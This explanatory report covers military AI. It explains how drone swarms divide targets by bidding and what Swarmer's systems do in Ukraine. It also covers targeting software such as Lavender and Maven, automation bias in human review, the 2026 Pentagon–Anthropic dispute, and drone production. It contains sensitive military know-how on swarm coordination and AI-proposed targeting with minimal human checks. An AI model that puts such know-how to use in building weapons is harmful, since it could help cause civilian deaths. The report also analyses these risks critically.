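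Leader and distributed designs have an advantage against jamming. A radio signal weakens with distance, so noise that drowns out the signal from an operator ten kilometres away may not drown out the signal from a drone a hundred metres away. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the short distance between drones as a reason Ukraine's swarms are less vulnerable to interference.

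### How bidding can find the best assignment

Suppose three drones have to search a wood, a road and a quarry, one drone to each. Each drone's software scores every area by how useful its own search there would be, given the distance, its battery charge and the quality of its camera.

| | Wood | Road | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Drone 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

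If the drones choose in turn, Drone 1 takes the wood for 9 points, Drone 2 takes the road for 3 and Drone 3 gets the quarry for 4, for a total of 16. The best assignment sends Drone 1 to the road (7), Drone 2 to the wood (8) and Drone 3 to the quarry (4), for a total of 19. Drone 1 loses two points by leaving the wood, but Drone 2 gains five by getting it. When drones choose in turn, the total also depends on the order. Of the six possible orders, one reaches 19 and another only 13.

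A central computer with all nine scores can compare the six possible assignments. With 25 drones, there are far too many assignments to compare one by one, but standard methods still find the best one quickly. Collecting all the scores in one place while an enemy is jamming the radio is often harder than finding the best assignment. Bidding avoids this problem because each drone sends only its bids, not its scores.

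Every area starts at a price of zero. A drone without an area subtracts each area's current price from its score for that area, then bids for the area with the highest result. Its bid raises that area's price by the difference between the highest result and the next highest, plus a small fixed step, here 0.1. Drone 1 scores the wood at 9 and the road at 7, so it bids 2.1 for the wood. At that price the wood is still worth 5.9 to Drone 2, compared with 3 for the road, so Drone 2 raises the price by 3, to 5.1, and takes the wood.

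| Bidder | Area | New price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Wood | 2.1 | Drone 1 holds the wood |
| Drone 2 | Wood | 5.1 | Drone 1 loses the wood |
| Drone 3 | Road | 1.1 | Drone 3 holds the road |
| Drone 1 | Road | 3.2 | Drone 3 loses the road |
| Drone 3 | Quarry | 2.2 | Every drone has an area |

Five bids are enough to reach the best assignment. The fixed step keeps two drones from matching each other's bids forever. It also ensures that the total score falls short of the best by no more than the step times the number of drones, here 0.3. Since all the scores are whole numbers, a total within 0.3 of the best must be the best. A larger step usually ends the bidding sooner and saves messages, but the group may end up with a worse assignment.

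### Swarmer in combat

Ukrainian units divide tasks in this general way with software from Swarmer, a company that started in Ukraine and is now based in Texas. Swarmer has not said whether its drones bid for tasks, but they compare similar quantities. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine had carried out swarm attacks for much of the past year. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarms in combat, according to the text reproduced in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. CSIS had found only small-scale experiments in its study, whose latest events date from December 2024.

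*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a common attack on a trench by one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, large quadcopters that can each carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets the search zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance to the target, battery level and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software registers the target as destroyed, so an error in assessing the damage could cause further strikes.

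A crew of three, made up of a planner, a navigator and an operator, does a job that used to take nine people. Groups are still small. The officer quoted by the Journal usually flew three drones and knew of units that had flown eight. Swarmer had tested its software with 25 drones, was preparing to test it with 100 and had designed it for up to 690. In May 2026 the company's president, Alex Fink, told investors that groups in Ukraine had grown from three drones to between eight and ten, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). According to DroneXL (2026), one operator can control 20 or more drones, but actual deployments are smaller.

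Swarmer has counted many more combat missions than one might expect from these groups. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, put the total at more than 70,000 in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), and by October 2025 the company had logged over 82,000. The count had passed 100,000 by March 2026, and Fink said in May that nearly 50 military units had contributed to it. In November, Swarmer (2026) still put it at "more than 100,000". Either the company has stopped updating the number or the missions have slowed down. A slowdown is at least possible, because the company no longer expects revenue from what was once its largest Ukrainian customer.

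Not all of these missions were swarm attacks. The count in the company's MarketBeat profile covers flights by drones that carried Swarmer's operating system "at varying degrees of autonomy", and Fink told investors that the basic version has no autonomy. Early missions included reconnaissance and mine-laying. When an analyst asked how many drones flew on each mission and whether the missions were strikes or surveillance, Fink described the types of mission but gave no breakdown. The officer who spoke to the Journal said his unit had used the swarm software more than a hundred times. The number of attacks in which several drones divided the work is therefore unknown and could be a small fraction of the 100,000.

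Fink said that at first the software flew the drones to the target area and back, and a pilot took over to fire. In the missions that Fink said were now the most common, the operator marks targets on the screen and the software decides which drone attacks which target. "That was not a decision for the operator to make," Fink said, because the drones near the target have better information about which of them is likely to hit it.

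If the operator marks each target, the Pentagon would probably class the system as semi-autonomous. The Journal's description is less clear. In it, the operator gives the drones a search zone "and the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean that the operator gives the order after seeing the target or before the drones find it. If the order comes before, the software would select the target, and the swarm would be an autonomous weapon system. Fink's more detailed account fits the reading in which the operator sees the target first, but he has an interest in stressing human control. He also told investors about a demonstration in Japan of an "autonomous seek-and-hit operation", so the company is at least working on software that both selects and attacks targets.

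The choice of drone can also affect bystanders. Kupriienko told Defense One that drones in a group can carry different payloads and choose the one that suits the target. An operator who approves an attack on a van next to a house needs to know how large a bomb the software may choose.

### What other states have shown

Russia uses far more attack drones than a Ukrainian swarm contains, but there is little evidence that they coordinate. In mid-2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* described six AI-equipped Russian drones flying as a group, each with distinct wing markings and a mobile-network modem. It suggested that they may have been testing swarm coordination. The markings could let one drone's camera recognise another. The group of about six that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was not transmitting, so those drones could not have exchanged bids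 by radio, although they may have followed a shared plan or watched each other.

The United States has used cheap attack drones in combat and is developing swarm software, but it has not yet combined the two. Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* that US forces first used the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136, in strikes on Iran in February 2026. That use is not evidence that the drones can divide tasks among themselves. American developers showed several swarm concepts at an Army exercise in Indiana in August 2025. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it was developing software to let one operator control a mixed group of unmanned systems (*Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms*, 2026).

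On March 25, 2026, the military channel of China's state broadcaster showed the whole operation of Atlas, the country's best-known drone swarm system, which consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a caution from a research institute of the state electronics company CETC that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute wants to judge swarms by qualities such as survivability and planning, which are hard to assess from a broadcast in which no enemy is jamming the radios or shooting.

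The evidence of swarms in combat is therefore strongest for Ukraine, while Russia has more drones. Militarnyi concludes that neither country has yet coordinated drones in large numbers.

### Lost messages and shared mistakes

In the search example, suppose nobody receives Drone 2's bid for the wood. Drone 1's list still assigns the wood to Drone 1, while Drone 2's list assigns it to Drone 2. Drone 3 takes the road. Every drone now has an area, so the bidding stops, with two drones in the wood and none at the quarry. The search is worth at most 14 points, less than the 16 the drones would have got by choosing in turn over a working link.

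In an attack, the same failure sends two drones to one target. This may only waste a drone, but it can also double the explosive the operator expected to use, or cause a second blast after people have come to help the wounded.

Drones can repeat their bids until the others confirm them, but the extra messages can clog the radio channel. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The traffic grows much faster than the group. If every drone reports separately to every other, three drones send six messages in each round, 25 drones send 600, and 100 drones send 9,900. Engineers can have each drone report only to its neighbours, or report less often, but the drones' lists are then more often out of date.

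A mistake can also spread when every message arrives intact. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that targeting software sometimes mistook shiny puddles for vehicles. If one drone reports such a puddle and two others accept the report, the group has three entries for a vehicle, all based on one camera's sighting. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 2 per cent of objects would all wrongly flag the same object about eight times in a million if their errors were independent. If two of them copy the first, the error rate stays at 2 per cent. Even without copying, drones that run the same software and look from similar angles will tend to make the same mistakes. Recording which camera made each sighting prevents double counting but does not help when all the drones make the same mistake.

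People can also introduce the error. Fink and a co-author, James Westlake, warn in *NATO Drones* (2026) that autonomy does not make up for unreliable intelligence and "can accelerate the consequences". Once communications begin to fail, they write, there may be little chance to correct poor information about the target. This is a notable admission from the president of a company that sells such software. They propose a common NATO standard for how recent, accurate and well-checked information must be before a swarm acts on it.

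### When two swarms meet

An army can test its own swarm before a war, but it can only guess how an enemy's software will respond. Suppose one army programs its scouting drones to scatter when interceptors approach and to attack the interceptors' launch site. The other army's software treats scattering as the start of an attack and launches more interceptors. Each rule might seem sensible to the people who wrote it, but together they could turn a scouting flight into a battle that neither commander ordered.

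Operators may see this too late, or their order to break off may arrive after the attack. A Swarmer operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to reduce the risk of interference. If each side's software takes one second to react to the other's last move, the two swarms can make 60 moves between messages, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second can cover 1.2 kilometres.

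Stock markets have had a similar problem. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall, but two armies at war have no comparable system that can pause both sides.

The evidence for this danger so far is limited to such comparisons and reasoning, since the reported targets of Ukraine's swarms have been soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Swarmer's software, as described in 2025, could not take evasive action under fire. But some of the capabilities that swarms could use to fight each other are beginning to appear. Euromaidan Press described Russian drones that could evade interceptors, and in May 2026 Swarmer announced a project to combine sensors, interceptor drones and guidance software in one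 system.

An army can lower the risk by confining its swarm to a fixed area, capping the number of strikes it may make without new approval, and having the drones withdraw when they lose contact, but each limit gives an advantage to an enemy that doesn't use it. Writers in the Chinese army's newspaper already argue that drone warfare is too fast for their chain of command, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). They want front-line officers to have more freedom to decide, but American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will allow it.

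## How AI software proposes targets and passes on orders

Decision-support systems recommend to commanders which truck, house or person to attack and which unit should do it, whereas the software on a drone may recognise a truck in a camera image. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, the United States in its war with Iran, and Ukraine along its front. Officials in all three countries say that people still make the final decision. How much this protects anyone depends on how long those people have to decide and what they know besides the software's recommendation.

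### From a sensor report to an order

A headquarters may receive drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and soldiers' reports about the same few streets. The software puts them on one map and works out which ones concern the same object. If a drone films a van at noon and an antenna picks up a phone in the same street five minutes later, the software may combine the two reports into a single entry.

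A program then scores each entry by how likely it is to be a military target. Suppose that one in 100 vans in a district belongs to the enemy's army, and that a certain kind of radio signal is ten times as common near an army van as near any other. Detecting that signal near a van raises the chance that the van is military from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 50 per cent. But if two agencies report the same signal, the software may count it as two clues and show 50 per cent when the correct figure is still about 9 per cent.

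Entries that score above a threshold go onto a target list, and a person approves or rejects each one. The software then matches approved targets with weapons, taking account of range, ammunition and flight time. Drones in a swarm solve the same problem by bidding for targets, but this software can also assign targets to artillery batteries and human pilots. The chosen crew receives the order on a screen.

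A force can therefore be AI-directed even when every drone has a human operator. Suppose 40 FPV pilots each receive a location, a picture of a vehicle and an instruction to strike it. Each pilot flies by hand and makes the last decision, so all 40 attacks have a human in the loop. But the pilots can only check that the vehicle on the screen matches the picture. They cannot tell why it is on the target list. If the officer who approves the list accepts nearly everything on it, the software in effect chooses whom the force attacks, and one scoring error can misdirect all 40 pilots on the same afternoon. None of their drones would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which is why CSIS wanted the definition to cover targeting software.

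### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of such software concerns the Israeli army's war in Gaza. Israeli journalists have described one program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), that proposes buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, that proposes people. The Conversation cites their report that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system had produced 100 a day.

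The account of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and, according to Progressive Hub, were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Most earlier warnings about AI in war concerned weapons that attack by themselves (Fortune, 2024), whereas Lavender only produced names.

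According to Abraham, the program learned from data on people whom the army already regarded as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for similar features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit had published a book under a pen name that gave examples of useful features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are weak clues in a war, because displaced civilians also change addresses and lose or share phones.

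At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes. Abraham's sources said the army approved its use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. From then on, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked person came home, often to his family. The sources also said the army was willing in the early weeks to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

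If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real connection to either group. As with a drone's detector in a town, a very low error rate is enough to produce this many mistakes, in this case about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target was a man would reveal a woman marked by mistake. It would not protect a man who had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone, and Abraham's sources mentioned both kinds of error.

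The army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its information systems as tools for analysts and Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, because a program that rates people by cross-referencing data could fit both descriptions. The more important disagreement is about what officers did. An overworked officer may spend only 20 seconds on the independent check that the directives require, so the army's account of its rules doesn't rebut the sources' account of their work.

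The six officers are anonymous, and no outsider has inspected the program or the sample behind the 90 per cent figure. Their account of hurried approval is still credible, because it reflects badly on them and some of them had taken part in the practice. The error rate is much less certain, partly because the sample was used to test whether people had links to an armed group, which is a looser standard than whether the army could lawfully attack them.

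### Maven in the Iran war and Delta in Ukraine

The American military uses the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video with software. Google worked on the project but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir built the current system, which shows many kinds of intelligence on one screen, where staff can select a target and send it to a unit that can strike it.

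The US military used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and insists that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler found that most of the military's AI systems are narrow programs that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He judges that they greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran, but that this did not bring strategic success.

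Attacking more targets can harm more civilians even if the software is no less accurate than the staff it assists. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, an air force that attacks 100 targets a day makes two such mistakes, and one that attacks 1,000 makes 20. At the higher rate, the officers who approve targets also have a tenth of the time for each one, unless the air force adds more officers. The number of proposals that officers rejected in Iran would therefore be better evidence of human control than the assurance that they made the final decision.

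Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield, and the Chinese army is now studying it. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers and found that Ukrainian authorities increasingly require makers of drones and sensors to connect their products to such systems. Besides drone video, Ukrainian forces collect sound recordings through a network called Zvook, and a program called Griselda extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. AI has replaced 99 per cent of the human labour for this kind of sound and text, so no person listens to or reads most of the material, and officers see only what the programs have picked out.

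The Ukrainian officers told CSIS that they wanted to automate everything up to the decision to strike and leave that decision to people. The plan includes a single system for drones and artillery, in which small drones wear down the defences around an important target before the guns fire at it. The swarm attacks and pilotless strikes since that study suggest that Ukraine has moved further towards automation.

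### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed many of the events it failed to report, though unaided students nearly always caught them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many students took it, even though the instruments showed it was wrong and they had been told the instruments were completely reliable.

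How much people rely on AI advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some of them with advice from an AI. The people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Short training courses may therefore leave officers with just enough knowledge to trust the software too much.

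One way to estimate the value of a human check is to imagine a program that proposes 100 targets and gets 90 right, the accuracy reported for Lavender.

| Human check | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Quick look that catches one obvious error | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Independent check that catches eight errors but also rejects 5% of right targets | 85.5 | 2 | 98% |

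The quick look takes 20 seconds per proposal, so an officer can review all 100 in 33 minutes, but it changes almost nothing. The independent check removes most of the errors but takes 20 minutes per proposal, or 33 hours for all 100. An army that bought the software for its speed then has to employ 60 times as many reviewers or attack fewer targets.

More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the proposal against. An officer who sees only a name and a score can do little except trust the score, but may notice that the phone changed hands last month if the intercepts and video are available too. Reviewers can also write down their own judgement before they see the program's, so that it doesn't influence them. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. To hold officers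 to accuracy, commanders also have to let them reject targets without penalty, and not demand a certain number of approvals each day.

An army can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to the list and counting how many they approve. It can also compare the reviewers' ordinary rejection rate with the program's error rate. If the program is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and officers reject only one, they are approving at least nine wrong targets.

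### Mistakes that software could prevent

People make terrible targeting errors without AI, and software could have caught some of them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. Just before they fired, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had it on a list of places that US forces must not attack. According to the US military's own investigation, nobody there noticed the match. A simple program can reliably make that comparison in a fraction of a second.

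People can also get something wrong that the machine has recorded correctly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. A second program that warned the captain of the discrepancy might have saved the people on the airliner.

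In both cases the software would have given people a reason not to fire. Armies can use the same technology to keep maps of hospitals and shelters up to date, to estimate how many civilians are in a building, or to flag a target whose supporting evidence is weeks old. An army can run these checks on the same system that generates targets, and the balance between the two uses depends largely on what its commanders ask for. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon keep and modernise its testing and oversight, and argues that soldiers will adopt AI widely only if they can trust it.

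### Language models at headquarters

A large language model is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples. Anthropic's chief executive listed the military's uses of Claude as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Pentagon used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

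Unlike an image detector, a language model can read 50 reports about a town, summarise them, answer an officer's questions and draft an order. Its mistakes can also be harder to spot. If men "carrying tools or possibly weapons" in a report become "armed men" in the summary, the summary still reads well, and an officer will find the error only by opening the original. When a model can also act by itself with little supervision, there may be no officer reading either the summary or the report.

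The Pentagon now wants to use several AI models instead of one. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model that might fall behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But a model can be fast and popular without being accurate, and Michael was defending the department's decision to drop Claude. Several models could check one another's summaries, but they would all repeat any error in the intelligence they were given.

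Use of AI outside the classified systems is uneven. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. The main record is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance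 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

The ban on autonomous warfare still allowed the military to use Claude to analyse intelligence for targets that an officer would then approve, so it could arguably have allowed a system like Lavender.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain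 risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused two days later. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the department had declined an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

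On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on March 3. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and complained that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

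The case for fearing sabotage weakened in Lin's court. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had said the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to the company's limits.

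The Pentagon's better argument follows from that explanation. Officials and scholars disagree on which weapons are autonomous, so a commander might not know whether a planned use would break the contract, and might not have time to ask. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty". This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid unrelated companies to do business with Anthropic.

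Two courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the same two judges had stressed that the model was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But the models that have replaced Claude are also unpredictable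 black boxes, so only the department's distrust of the company sets Claude apart.

The terms for the remaining suppliers have also drawn criticism. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed that agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message in a statement from Anthropic.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October,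 and even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige it to start again, since Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers.

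## What it takes to build a large force of drones and ground robots

An army with 100 drones has little use for software that proposes 1,000 targets a day. Ukraine and Russia each make millions of small drones a year, while the United States, with a far larger defence budget, failed to buy even a few thousand under its best-known programme. Besides factories, a large force needs parts, trained crews, radio links, repair shops and commanders willing to change how they fight. Ground robots now make tens of thousands of supply and evacuation trips a month for Ukraine's army, but they seldom attack, and no army is close to doing without infantry.

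### How many drones each country makes

Published production figures mix plans, estimates and deliveries, and often count different kinds of drone.

| Country | Made or delivered | Planned | Typical prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025; an estimated 8–9 million in 2026 | 20 million drones a year | Most expendable drones under $1,000; interceptors under $2,000 |
| Russia | Millions a year, with no official count | 7 million in 2026; 130,000 larger aircraft a year by 2030 | Molniya from $300; Lancet about $50,000 |
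| China | Over 80% of the world's commercial drones; military output unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished for military drones |
| United States | Hundreds under Replicator by August 2025 | 340,000 under Drone Dominance | Switchblade about $100,000 |

Ukraine's drone output has roughly doubled in a year. In July 2026 President Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million drones a year and could produce 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukrainian factories would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The two figures are compatible if Zelensky was including other kinds of drone or describing the pace in July. Neither figure is audited, but both are above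 the 7 million that Ukraine had planned for the year.

The defence ministry has better records of what it buys, but it publishes ratios, not totals. By October 11 its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline is wrong because 3.7 times as many drones is an increase of 270 per cent, and because the ministry was counting deliveries, not production. Deliveries may have grown faster than production because the state now buys drones that charities and individual brigades used to pay for.

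Russia also planned to make 7 million drones in 2026. According to CSIS, its draft aviation strategy sets much lower targets of about 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, but these are for larger aircraft, many of them civilian. The best public indicator for China is its share of the commercial drone market, which Steckler puts at over 80 per cent worldwide and 90 per cent in the United States. This share is a better guide to what Chinese factories could make in a war than to what the Chinese army has in stock.

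Better software can partly substitute for more factories. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300. If a $500 drone arrives 15 per cent of the time, each arrival costs about $3,300. If the module raises that to 75 per cent, the drone costs $800 but each arrival costs about $1,070, and the army needs a fifth as many drones for the same number of arrivals. Steckler adds that these strikes are still imprecise, so many of the drones that arrive destroy nothing.

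### Whose parts are inside

Most cheap drones depend on Chinese parts. China dominates the supply of batteries and of the rare earth metals used in the magnets of electric motors. A drone also needs an advanced processor for its AI and many simpler chips for its flight controls, radio and sensors. Steckler expects China to control the world market for the simpler chips too. Both armies in Ukraine buy Chinese components, so Chinese officials could slow production on either side by restricting exports.

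Ukraine has replaced some Chinese products with its own. Molloy cites the Shmavik, a Ukrainian substitute for the Mavic, a camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI. But a drone assembled in Kyiv can still have Chinese motors, and Steckler finds that Ukraine has not been able to fully end its reliance on China.

The United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons, which makes its drones more expensive, though many drones on the Pentagon's list of approved models still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Building a drone in America costs much more than building one in Ukraine, partly because of wages. A Ukrainian electronics manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000. One manufacturer told Steckler's source that building a drone in America is "literally 100 times more expensive", but that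 can't be true of most drones, since a $500 Ukrainian model would then cost $50,000, and the Pentagon's current programme has budgeted about $3,200 for each drone.

Russian drones depend more on American than on Chinese suppliers for the computer parts that run AI. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the components. Sanctions have not stopped this trade, because the parts are ordinary commercial electronics that pass easily through resellers.

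Smugglers would get around a Chinese ban on motors and batteries too, but it would probably do more damage than the American chip sanctions have, because these parts are harder to smuggle in the numbers needed. Thousands of processors fit into a few suitcases, while the 340,000 drones the Pentagon wants would need 340,000 batteries and, if they were all quadcopters, about 1.4 million motors. An army could stockpile parts beforehand, but batteries deteriorate in storage and drone designs change every few months.

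### How many people a thousand drones need

An army that wants 1,000 drones in the air at once needs 3,000 people if each drone takes a crew of three. If each crew can manage 25 drones, the army needs 40 crews, or 120 people. In combat, Swarmer's groups have been closer to eight or ten drones.

| Drones per crew of three | Crews | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 8 | 125 | 375 |
| 25 | 40 | 120 |

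These numbers cover one shift. To keep flying around the clock in eight-hour shifts, the army would need three times as many people, or 9,000 with the first arrangement and 360 with the last.

It would also need an enormous supply of drones. If each one flies for half an hour and does not come back, keeping 1,000 in the air takes 2,000 launches an hour, or 48,000 a day. Steckler puts Ukraine's use at roughly 9,000 a day, which with the same flight time would keep an average of fewer than 200 in the air along the whole front. Drones that return or fly longer need fewer launches but more maintenance.

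The table also leaves out everyone who does not fly or supervise a drone. Support staff fit batteries and warheads, carry drones to the launch site, launch them and repair damaged ones. They also charge batteries, install software, drive supplies forward and guard the crews. Suppose these jobs take 500 people for every 1,000 drones in the air. The force then has 3,500 people if each drone needs a crew of three, and 620 if each crew handles 25 drones. The software cuts the number of operators by 96 per cent but the whole force by only 82 per cent. Four out of five of the remaining people are support staff, and better swarm software would barely reduce their number.

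Large numbers of drones are hard to launch and transport. Medium-sized and larger winged drones take off from catapults, and a representative of an American defence company told Steckler that catapults in Ukraine are scarce and reliably break after about 20 launches. An army that launched 1,000 such drones a day would break about 50 catapults a day. If each drone weighs five kilograms with its battery and warhead, 1,000 of them weigh five tonnes, and the army has to move them along roads that the enemy watches with drones.

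Using many drone models slows repair, because each one needs its own spare parts and instructions. Ukrainian units use handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones, and adapting new AI software to all of them takes hours of engineering work. Molloy considers common designs and interchangeable parts necessary to avoid a "zoo of drones", and Ukrainian companies have begun to adopt them.

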